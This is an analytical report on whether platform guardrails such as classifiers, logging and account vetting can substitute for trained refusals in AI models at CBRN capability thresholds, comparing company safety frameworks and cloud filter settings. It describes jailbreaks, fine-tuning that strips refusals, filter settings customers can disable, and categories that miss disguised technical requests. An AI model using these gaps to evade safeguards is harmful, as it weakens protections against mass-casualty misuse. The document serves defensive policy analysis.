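# Platform guardrails as substitutes for model-level safeguards at capability thresholds

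## Thresholds, safeguards and the parties who run them

Companies that train the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when a model acquires one. A framework typically names a level of ability, such as enough skill in biology to help an amateur make a weapon, and requires extra protections for models that reach it. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or can keep dangerous material out of the training data. Platform-level guardrails are part of the service through which customers reach the model, and include filters, logs, human reviewers and rules about who may hold an account. The question is whether platform-level guardrails can replace model-level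 safeguards once a model is dangerous enough that its developer may release it only with protection.

### A threshold and what follows from it

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model can be deployed only with extra safeguards. The usual example concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a model reaches the first such threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them contain thresholds of some kind, though the companies word them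 differently.

"Help" here means uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with the other tools available. A model that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift, because the person could get the same information from a library.

Developers try to measure uplift with controlled trials. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes one that gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet but no Claude model, and the other had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans with a detailed rubric. The internet group scored 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, scored 63%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. The uplift of 2.53 times was below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set, and every participant made critical errors.

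Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, but Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The caution is understandable, since an uplift of 2.8 times corresponds to a score of 70%, well inside the trial's margin of error. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4, at 1.70 times, kept the ordinary protections. Anthropic has since required the stronger safeguards for every model at least about as capable as Opus 4, without repeating the costly trial each time. It also concedes that such scores are hard to translate into real danger. The skill of likely attackers is unknown, experts disagree about how much laboratory know-how a person can pick up from text, and the tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

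Required safeguards are the protections that a framework ties to a threshold. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic justified requiring them by arguing that a model past the CBRN threshold could greatly increase the number of people able to cause CBRN damage, and that there was no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, divides the deployment decision into two questions in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Developers first ask whether the model has a capability that could enable extreme harm if they released it without further safeguards. If it does, they ask whether safeguards reduce the risk enough to deploy it. A platform guardrail can affect only the second answer, because it doesn't change what the model is able to do, whereas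 removing knowledge from the training data could, if it worked, keep the model below the capability threshold.

When safeguards lag behind model development, the remaining option is to delay release. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep pace with development.

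### Developer, host and customer

A model reaches its users through three parties. The developer trains the model, the host serves it from its cloud, and the customer is the organisation or person who pays to use it. When a hospital uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic is the developer, Amazon the host and the hospital the customer. If the hospital buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic is both developer and host. Amazon also trains its own models, and is the developer of those. Customers often build products on top of the model for users who have no direct contact with the developer or the host.

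The division matters because the developer makes the commitment in its own framework, but another company may run the safeguards needed to keep that commitment.

### One request, from login to suspension

Suppose an employee of a food company asks a model how to grow a bacterium in larger quantities. The question is routine if the bacterium is used to make yoghurt, but alarming if it causes anthrax. On a well-guarded service, the request passes through seven steps.

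1. The employee logs in. The service identifies the account and looks up what it may do. Most accounts carry the standard protections, and a few have looser ones because someone has vetted the customer. This step lies outside the weights.
2. An input filter scores the question. The filter may be a small AI model trained for the purpose, or a general one with an instruction to say whether a text is harmful. Above a chosen score the service blocks the request. This too is outside the weights.
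3. The model reads the question and answers or declines. Its refusal comes from training, in which the developer showed it examples of requests to turn down and rewarded the behaviour it wanted. This step is in the weights.
4. An output classifier scores the answer. Anthropic (2026), in plans it first posted in October 2024, described one that updates its score as each fragment of text appears, so that the service can cut an answer off halfway. The classifier is outside the weights.
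5. The service stores the question and answer in a log, again outside the weights. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the service keeps neither once it has answered.
6. Slower checks follow, also outside the weights. In the same plans a cheap model would scan stored conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. People may look as well: on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorised employees assess some of the content that automated systems flag, as Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes.
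7. If the review turns up abuse, the operator can warn the customer, restrict or suspend the account, or in severe cases go to the police. Nothing in the weights changes.

Only the refusal at step 3 belongs to the model, but a few techniques are harder to categorize. Anthropic can respond to a suspicious request by adding instructions to the text that the model receives. This control is outside the weights, but it works only if the model follows the instructions. Linear probes, another difficult case, are simple classifiers that use the model's internal calculations as input instead of its words, so a host without access to those internals could not build them. They need little compute and add little delay, but the operator generally has to retrain them for each new version of the model.

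A service may put more effort into some of the seven steps than others. By February 2026 Anthropic had given less weight to scanning conversations afterwards, which it had not found actionable enough to prioritise. Review after the fact still has uses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's investigators disrupted operations in seven areas of harm, including biological misuse, between December 2025 and August 2026.

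Steps 5 to 7 come too late to stop the answer that triggered them, so their value depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of exchanges over weeks or months, though it says it is unsure of this. If that is right, a suspension after the third exchange could still prevent most of the help. If one long session were enough to produce a workable plan, the suspension would achieve little.

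Steps 2 to 4 can fail in two ways. One is a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. The attacker might rephrase the request, present it as fiction or split it into parts. The other is a false positive, when a filter blocks a harmless request, such as the one about yoghurt. A classifier produces a score, so the operator has to choose a cut-off. For any given classifier, a stricter cut-off catches more dangerous text but also blocks more harmless text. Trained refusals have the same problem, since developers who patch a model against jailbreaks can end up with one that declines ordinary medical questions.

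Developers use red-teaming to find out how easily a control fails. People or automated systems deliberately attack the control and report what gets through. Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks of its biological classifiers, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October 2026 it completed an automated red-teaming system, which it had compared with those outsiders' efforts.

### Where a control sits, who operates it, who can switch it off

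A guardrail can sit outside the model without being run by the cloud company or optional for the customer. Discussions of guardrails often conflate these three properties, but two examples show that they are separate.

Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons are separate from the model's weights, but Anthropic runs them and customers have to accept them. They apply to its more capable models on Amazon's and Google's clouds as well as on its own service, and Anthropic sends identical batches of test prompts to all three to check that they block the same content. A customer with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption, which Anthropic grants only after manual vetting.

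The content filter on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, is also outside the model's weights. Amazon operates the filter, and customers decide whether to apply it to their requests.

The term "platform-level" covers both controls, so it doesn't show which one a malicious customer could leave off. For a capability threshold, that is close to the most important fact about a control, because the customer may be the person the safeguard exists to stop. An optional filter protects an honest hospital from its own users' mistakes, but a customer who wants the dangerous answer can leave it off.

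Safeguards trained into a model's weights are not necessarily permanent either. Many services let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Research cited by the Frontier Model Forum found that a few dozen harmful examples were sometimes enough to undo trained refusals. Anthropic therefore filters customers' fine-tuning data and tests the resulting models, so a platform guardrail protects a model-level safeguard. No such check is possible with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run without the platform's guardrails, and retrain to remove its refusals. Someone who steals a model's weights can do the same, and Anthropic says it guards its weights to prevent access without deployment protections.

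A model's developer, like its customer, might turn a control off. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had disabled the blocking at steps 2 and 4. It also prevented traffic from being recorded as flagged or sent for review, so step 6 failed too. The raw transcripts survived, but nobody could find the dangerous exchanges without going back through them. When Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. This is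 fairly reassuring about what the contractors did. The controls are less reassuring, because one setting removed several layers that look independent on a diagram, and anyone examining only the model would have found nothing wrong.

### Two meanings of "substitute"

Calling platform guardrails a substitute for model-level safeguards could mean that the guardrails replace those safeguards. The model would then answer anything, like the version of Claude in the uplift trial, and the service around it would have to catch every dangerous exchange. Testing this claim requires putting a fully compliant model behind the guardrails and having skilled attackers try to get dangerous help from it.

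The word could also mean that guardrails make up for safeguards that exist but are weak. This is much closer to how developers work today. Anthropic acknowledges that many widely known jailbreaks get past the refusals of most current models, and that without its classifiers an attacker could get sustained help with a weapon relatively easily. It keeps the refusals but does not expect them to be enough on their own. Safeguards can also compensate for one another in other ways. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model with more reliable trained behaviour might need fewer restrictions on access. When a customer needs the standard protections loosened, Anthropic calls vetting that customer a "compensating control", which means one guardrail substitutes for another.

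Evidence that a platform guardrail can compensate for weak model-level safeguards does not show that it can replace them. If red-teamers fail to get past a model's refusals and a classifier together, they have shown that the combination withstands their attacks but have learned little about the classifier on its own. A classifier compensates only to the extent that it stops prompts the model fails to refuse, so it adds very little if the same technique defeats both.

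## What the frameworks demand of a safeguard

A company could rule out platform-level guardrails as a replacement for model-level safeguards by making trained refusals a condition of deployment. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI have not done so. They commit to a result and can reach it with protections inside or outside the model's weights. Anthropic's 2025 rules did require the company to train its models to refuse, but the requirement is easy to overlook because it sat in a lower standard.

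### Microsoft: score, mitigate, score again

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, evaluators rate a model low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous ability. They try to draw out everything the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. A model rates high for CBRN weapons if it gives someone with a scientific or technical education meaningful uplift towards a known weapon. Microsoft can release models rated low or medium under its ordinary rules, but those rated high or critical require further review and mitigation.

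Microsoft groups its examples of mitigations under four headings. Harm refusal means the model does not return dangerous information. Deployment guidance documents the model's limits and prohibited uses. Monitoring includes watching for abuse, in line with the company's product terms, and responding to it. Phased release gives trusted users access first. Only harm refusal concerns the model's own behavior, and Microsoft presents it only as an example. The list does not include threat-specific classifiers, but the text does not rule them out.

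Evaluators then reassess the model, which must be rated low or medium. If Microsoft cannot lower the rating to medium or below, it promises to pause development and deployment until mitigations improve.

Microsoft's second assessment more plausibly measures what a user can get out of the model with its protections in place than what the model could do without them. The lowest CBRN level includes a model that does not respond to weapons questions, even if it has the relevant knowledge. Evaluators may also take system-level mitigations into account, and Microsoft calls its approach "outcome-oriented". However, Microsoft also writes that the assessment must find the model's capabilities low or medium. Read literally, this means only a change to the weights could lower the score, since a platform filter doesn't change capabilities.

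That reading allows platform guardrails, but it makes the result depend heavily on how evaluators prompt the model. A model with weak refusals could refuse every plain question and score low, yet still comply when jailbroken. Microsoft includes adversarial testing in the first assessment but does not specify how hard evaluators must try to bypass the mitigations in the second.

### Amazon: prevent reliable elicitation

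Under its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon evaluates a model's capabilities and its safeguards separately. A "maximal capability evaluation" tests the outer limit of what the model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" then tests whether the protections are adequate. Once a model reaches a threshold, Amazon commits to measures that prevent anyone from eliciting the dangerous capability, and it will not deploy the model if those measures fall short.

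Amazon's example of an adequate result is that malicious actors cannot reliably elicit the capability. This is a lower bar than preventing elicitation altogether, because an attacker who gets one good answer in a hundred attempts has not elicited the capability reliably, even if that answer contained the only information they lacked. The standard makes much more sense if building a weapon takes many answers than if it takes one.

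Amazon lists runtime filters beside two model-level safeguards, data filtering and alignment training, without ranking the three. It calls the filters "a first and last line of defense" and values them because they allow a quick response to new threats or to gaps in the model's alignment. The company also trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning by customers. Its security measures have to protect the guardrails as well as the weights, because an intruder who could remove a filter could do much of the same harm without stealing the model.

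### OpenAI: "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may deploy a model with High capability only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards during development too. Staff list the plausible ways the harm could occur and match each with specific safeguards. They also choose how to measure each safeguard's efficacy and what result would be good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the findings, and the company's leaders decide.

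Against malicious users, OpenAI suggests three claims that such a review might establish:

- Robustness: users cannot elicit the capability, for instance because the model refuses and its refusals withstand jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring: if the model does help, automated and human reviewers catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access: the people who have access are not going to use it to cause severe harm.

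Usage monitoring and trust-based access are both platform-level safeguards. Monitoring is also meant for cases where the model has already failed to refuse. OpenAI leaves open whether a deployment needs all three claims or could rest on one, and describes the longer list of examples in its appendix as illustrative. A model that answered every request could therefore qualify on paper if its users were trustworthy enough or its monitors fast enough.

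A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the standard for High capability is very vague and that nobody can tell what level of assurance would suffice. I think the complaint is fair. Requiring an efficacy threshold for each safeguard does constrain OpenAI, but OpenAI sets those thresholds case by case, so the meaning of "sufficiently" can change between deployments.

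OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change. Its safeguards must still be more protective than the other developer's.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal requirements and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had determined that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its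 first model to cross the threshold. The 2025 framework has no safeguard standard for the Critical level and directs OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified one.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protection as layers of alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. These layers again include controls both inside and outside the model's weights.

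### Google DeepMind and the EU Code of Practice

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the definition METR quotes, these are levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". The definition doesn't specify whether those measures should be in the model or on the platform.

The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows a wider range of measures. Companies that sign it define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, but they may also refer to its propensities or an estimate of the risk, among other things. A better filter could lower an estimate of risk and, with it, the model's tier, but it would not change a tier based only on capability.

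METR found deployment mitigations in all twelve policies and describes them as "access and model-level measures". This description fits the texts above, in which companies mix the two kinds freely.

### Anthropic's seven criteria of 2025

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) deployment standard was more detailed. It applied to models that had crossed the CBRN threshold or might have, and its overall target was robustness to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out the seven criteria for meeting it, with the evidence for each.

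1. Threat modelling. The company had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways an adversary could cause a catastrophe with the system. It kept the details of its threat models internal and published a summary.
2. Defence in depth. It had to build a series of layers, each of which could catch attempts that got past the one before. It pointed to trained refusals and to classifiers on inputs and outputs, backed by several ways of learning about jailbreaks that beat them all.
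3. Red-teaming. Tests had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently from any generally accessible system.
4. Rapid remediation. It had to find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough that they did not meaningfully increase an adversary's ability to cause catastrophic harm. It said that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that deeper flaws might take weeks or months.
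5. Monitoring. It had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was within the accepted range of risk, and review that evidence regularly. This is monitoring of the safeguards, and differs from watching users for abuse. If something material changed, a designated officer had to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.
6. Trusted users. Before giving anyone a version with reduced safeguards, it had to show that other controls, such as vetting, secure access and logging, provided equivalent assurance.
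7. Third-party environments. It had to document how its models would meet the other six criteria on a partner's platform, where the safeguards might differ. It wrote this documentation but withheld it as confidential.

None of the seven requires a safeguard in the model's weights. The defence-in-depth clause mentions refusal only as an example of a layer. However, ASL-3 added to the requirements of a lower standard, ASL-2, which included training models to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic therefore could not have met its own rules in 2025 by putting a model that refused nothing behind a classifier, however good the classifier was.

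The red-teaming criterion covers only "generally accessible" systems, so it leaves out versions for vetted customers, which fall under the trusted-user clause. A system can still meet the criterion if attackers succeed occasionally, or if their ability to cause harm rises only slightly. That rise is relative to "other available tools", and companies choose different tools for the comparison. Anthropic measured harm against what attackers could have used in 2023, and OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021. Microsoft compares a model with whatever is available now, including open-weight models, so each stronger open-weight release makes the same dangerous answer count as less uplift and leaves less for the safeguards to prevent. A baseline fixed in the past avoids this problem, but it counts some help that an attacker could already get elsewhere.

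Anthropic also defined "robust" as placing significant obstacles in the most likely paths to an AI-assisted weapon, arguing that nobody can put a well-founded number on the risk of one. It rejected stricter readings that would require blocking every path, or blocking the likely ones perfectly. Among these paths, it worried most about a publicly known universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most questions in a dangerous field. It expected an effective one to be available on at most 10–20% of days, though it thought that answers obtained through it would usually be worse.

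This is a defensible reading of an ambiguous text, but the company wrote the standard, chose the interpretation and judged that it had passed. Outsiders can examine much of the evidence on red-teaming and repair, but none of the detailed evidence on partner platforms. Anthropic's later account of testing its classifiers across cloud platforms provides some of the missing evidence, but it does not replace the withheld document.

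### What version 3 changed

Anthropic described the Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its measures would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, divides that commitment into what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic attributes the split to a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace if careful developers stop while others continue.

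For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The plan's most concrete minimum is a platform-level guardrail: classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic had deployed against these weapons. The protections also include access controls for exempt customers, red-teaming, payments for reported jailbreaks and intelligence on new ones. The plan's list doesn't mention trained refusal, but it is open-ended, and Anthropic still trains its models to refuse.

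Tying the minimum to an earlier classifier makes it easier to check than "sufficiently minimize", because testers can run the old and new classifiers against the same attacks. But the minimum stays fixed while attackers improve. Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation too, but cannot guarantee this.

Under the industry recommendation, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its weights. Anthropic thinks this will probably require restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or" measures for quickly detecting and acting on violations, with a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably and sustainably get around them. The "and/or" means that fast detection can replace restrictions on behaviour, provided the argument holds up. For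 models that could help create novel weapons, the argument must also cover well-resourced teams.

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its mitigations and how well they work. It must follow the practices it describes or track and report noteworthy departures from them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It adds that the net effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

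Replacing the seven criteria with a single argument also makes guardrails harder to assess, because the argument can be persuasive overall even if it is weak on one point, such as partner platforms. Under the seven criteria, a reader could see which one a company had failed.

### Six tests for a control

The companies' clauses and the threats they describe yield six tests that can apply to any control, whether it is built into the model's weights or operates outside them.

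1. It covers the named threat. The control has to stop the danger that defines the threshold, which a filter for violent language may not do even though weapons are violent.
2. It resists determined attackers. Blocking people who ask plainly is not enough, because the people a threshold exists for will try something else when the plain question fails.
3. Nobody can switch it off without equivalent controls taking its place. This extends Anthropic's clause on trusted users to any setting that a customer, host or developer can change.
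4. It sees patterns across requests. If an attacker needs dozens of exchanges, as Anthropic expected, the evidence of misuse may lie in the series and not in any one question.
5. The operator can repair it quickly. Every company here expects to find failures, and the harm from a failure grows with the time it stays open.
6. Someone has tested it on the system as deployed. Anthropic's largest red-teaming exercises used earlier classifiers than those it put into service. It warned that the deployed ones were smaller and blocked less harmless text, and so might be less robust.

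No company requires every control to pass all six tests. A classifier that judges each request alone could fail the fourth test and still be worth having if log review covers the gap. The tests identify gaps in each control and show whether any remain when all the controls are considered together.

In the table, "required" means the company makes the point a condition or commitment, and "partly" means the point appears as an example, an option or a narrower clause.

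| Test | Microsoft | Amazon | OpenAI | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the named threat | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Resists determined attackers | Partly | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| No switching off without equivalent controls | Silent | Partly | Partly | Required | Partly |
| Sees patterns across requests | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
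| Quick repair | Partly | Partly | Partly | Required | Partly |
| Tested as deployed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Required | Partly |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Amazon protects its guardrails against unauthorised removal, but has no rule for a customer who is allowed to turn one off. OpenAI's trust-based access is similar to Anthropic's trusted-user clause, but does not require equivalent assurance. Microsoft gives trusted users early access to a model, which differs from giving them access with fewer safeguards, and its framework has no clause on who may disable a mitigation.

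Microsoft and Amazon both evaluate a model again after adding safeguards, but neither specifies that evaluators must use the same service and settings as a customer. OpenAI comes closer, because it assesses safeguards for a particular deployment and reassesses them if a significant change, such as opening the model to fine-tuning, makes the old assessment inapplicable.

The fourth test has the weakest support in the texts, although the threat models give a strong reason for it. OpenAI's usage monitoring comes closest, since catching a user before harm reaches a certain scale implies tracking that user's activity over time. Amazon says its threat teams are building the ability to track advanced attackers. Microsoft mentions abuse monitoring but weighs it against privacy and its contracts with customers, which may limit what it can monitor. Anthropic considered an attacker who asks only harmless-looking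 questions and judged success unlikely, because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts. Its published report includes no separate test of that claim, and a classifier that sees one harmless-looking question at a time has little information for detecting the attack.

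## General content filters and the settings customers control

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer their cloud customers a general content filter, which screens text for broad categories of harm such as hate, violence and sexual content. Businesses use these filters to keep offensive material out of their products. *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of an online shop that doesn't want its assistant to use inappropriate language. Whether such a filter could also serve as a safeguard for a model at a capability threshold depends on what it detects and who controls its settings.

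### From text to a decision

Microsoft runs its filter on Foundry, its cloud service for AI models. The filter operates when someone sends a message to a customer's chatbot.

1. The service passes the latest message to classifiers for four categories of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.
2. The classifiers rate the message as safe, low, medium or high severity in each category.
3. The service compares each rating with a threshold. The default for text is medium, so ratings of medium and high count as violations.
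4. If there is a violation, the service either blocks the message or only annotates it. Annotating means returning the ratings to the customer's software, which can then decide what to do.
5. If the message gets through, the model answers and the service checks the answer in the same way.

Microsoft estimates that each check adds 50 to 100 milliseconds.

The filter and the model's training can stop different requests. In Microsoft's exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, students first ask for help getting away from a bank robbery, which the default filter may block. They then ask for an offensive joke about Scotsmen, which the filter may allow but the model may decline because of its training.

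Amazon's Bedrock filter rates confidence instead of severity, so mildly unpleasant text gets a high rating if the classifier is very sure that it belongs to a category. Google's Gemini filters can use both measures. Severity matters a great deal for catastrophic threats, because an operator might reasonably block an answer with a small chance of containing weapon instructions while allowing a probable insult. Bedrock customers can partly achieve this by filtering some categories more strictly than others.

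The names of the settings are also confusing. "High" is the strictest setting on Bedrock, but on Foundry a "High" threshold catches only the most severe content, which makes it the loosest setting short of turning the filter off. Microsoft labels it "most restrictive" in its current documentation, contradicting its own definition. A customer who trusted the label could loosen the filter by mistake.

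### Defaults, options and approvals

The table compares the main settings. Google has two columns because it offers both Gemini-specific filters and Model Armor, a separate screening service that also works with models on other clouds. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.

| | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Gemini safety settings | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
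| Harm categories | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit, dangerous content | The four Gemini categories, plus CSAM |
| On by default | All four, at medium severity for text | None until the customer creates a guardrail | None of the four since Gemini 2.5 Flash; CSAM and personal-data filters always on | CSAM filter, once the customer uses the service |
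| Any customer may | Choose low, medium or high thresholds | Choose any strength, including none, or detect without blocking | Choose a threshold or leave the filter off | Choose confidence levels, or log without blocking |
| Needs the host's approval | Turning a harm filter partly or fully off | Nothing | On some models, receiving scores without blocking | Nothing |
| Enforcement across accounts | Customers assign guardrails within a project | Yes, since April 2026 | Through Model Armor | Yes, but a project can override it |

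Of the three, only Microsoft both turns on a full set of harm filters and requires customers to get its approval to turn them off. It currently accepts applications only from customers managed by one of its account teams or enrolled in an eligible programme. A separate form covers changes to abuse monitoring.

Customers can weaken some filtering without approval. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which describes the older version of the Foundry portal, any customer can raise a threshold from medium to high and switch off the filter that looks for jailbreaks. A customer can also override the model's filter configuration for an individual request by choosing a different one.

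Customers can also override a model's guardrail when they use it in an agent, which is a model set up to take actions with software tools. A guardrail assigned to the agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks the user's question and the final answer for violence, but not the content passing between the agent and its tools. Someone who inspected only the model's settings would not learn how the service filters the agent.

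The approval rule doesn't cover every model on the same cloud. Foundry's older portal also hosts models from its wider catalogue on what Microsoft calls serverless endpoints, and customers can turn off content filtering for these with a toggle, as Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* explains. If customers connect to these models through an interface other than Microsoft's standard one, there is no filtering unless they add it themselves.

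Amazon leaves more to the customer, who has to create a guardrail before anything is filtered. The customer can use the standard categories, add a filter for jailbreaks and other prompt attacks, ban particular words, or describe "denied topics" in ordinary language. The example of a denied topic in AWS's *Create your guardrail* is illegal investment advice. A customer could presumably describe a weapons topic too, but that would be the customer's own safeguard and would protect only their service. The content filters don't check a model's reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer.

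Since April 2026, an organisation has been able to enforce one Bedrock guardrail across all its accounts (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). Individual accounts and applications can add their own guardrails, which Bedrock enforces alongside the organisation's. Access policies could already make guardrails mandatory (Enterprise AI World, *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI*), but the new system lets a central security team do this from one account.

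Google leaves its four adjustable Gemini filters off by default because of the model's "inherent safety", according to its *Safety settings*. Google thus relies on model-level safeguards to make a platform guardrail unnecessary in most cases, which is the reverse of the substitution this report examines. One setting, which returns harm scores without blocking anything, is not available to all users of released models, but this restriction adds little protection because the default setting doesn't block anything either. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* also lists filters that customers cannot adjust, which cover CSAM and sensitive personal data.

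Google Cloud administrators can set minimum protections, or "floors", for Model Armor across an organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. However, according to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, a project's own settings take precedence over inherited ones. Someone with the right permission can also disable the inherited settings, so the protection they give depends on how well the organisation controls who has that permission.

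### The missing category

None of the four products has an adjustable category specifically for CBRN weapons or advanced cyber misuse, but some broader categories overlap with these threats. Microsoft's violence category includes weapons and terrorism, and its medium level covers instructions for violent acts that could cause mass harm. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines Amazon's misconduct category as including seeking or giving information about criminal activity. Google's dangerous content category includes instructions for harmful acts and weapons.

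Google also promises protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons that are always active on Gemini models and that customers can't change. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* calls these "built-in core protections" but doesn't specify whether they are in the weights or on the platform. Its separate list of fixed filters includes personal data and prohibited content such as CSAM, but doesn't mention weapons. This suggests that trained refusals may provide at least some of the protection, although "prohibited content" could cover more than CSAM. Either way, the protections are separate from the adjustable filters and come much closer to what a capability threshold requires.

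A question can be dangerous without resembling what a general filter is built to detect. In the earlier example, an employee asks how to grow a bacterium in larger quantities. The question contains no insults, sexual content or mention of injury. An answer about nutrients and temperature would read like a biology manual whether the bacterium was harmless or deadly.

Microsoft's definitions make a safe rating likely in such cases. Its "safe" level for violence includes terms related to violence in science, medicine and education, as well as technical specifications for guns, which is sensible if the aim is to avoid blocking textbooks. But Foundry never blocks text rated safe, so even the strictest customer setting would not help. A person who openly asked how to kill many people would probably get a higher rating, since Microsoft counts instructions for violence as harmful. The filter is weak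 against technical requests that don't reveal their purpose, and someone with basic scientific training, the person the CBRN threshold describes, could ask many such questions.

Amazon defines violence even more narrowly, as threatening or glorifying injury. Its misconduct category is more relevant, but a classifier still has to detect that a technical question concerns a crime.

### How well the filters detect harm

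*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guardrails, including Bedrock's and Azure Content Safety, which supplies the classifiers for Foundry. The researchers extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, such as finance, law and cybersecurity. They used language models with weak safeguards to write examples that broke the rules, then produced harmless counterparts on the same topics, for a total of more than 100,000 examples. Because of this pairing, a filter could not do well simply by flagging sensitive subjects.

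The next table shows the percentage of harmful examples each product detected, with the highest rate among all 19 guardrails for comparison.

| Field | Azure Content Safety | Bedrock Guardrails | Highest of the 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.8% | 79.7% | 90.2% |
| Code generation | 0.1% | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| Finance | 0.0% | 53.0% | 86.0% |
| Law | 0.3% | 33.1% | 86.6% |
| Social media messages | 12.7% | 27.9% | 85.1% |

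Azure's categories help explain its 1.8% score for cybersecurity. They cover harms such as hateful and sexual content. A phishing email need not contain either, and malware rarely does, so the filter is unlikely to flag them. Bedrock has a category for criminal activity, which may explain much of its lead. A guardrail that used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, as its judge had the highest cybersecurity score, so much better detection was possible in 2025, at least on examples like these.

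The detection rate alone can be misleading, because a filter that flagged everything would score 100%. Kang and colleagues also calculated F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged examples that really are harmful. Bedrock's F1 of 80.2 for cybersecurity implies it wrongly flagged about one in five harmless examples, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. That could be a serious nuisance for a security company. However, these harmless examples were deliberately difficult, so everyday traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms. The guardrails generally missed harmful text rather than blocking too much.

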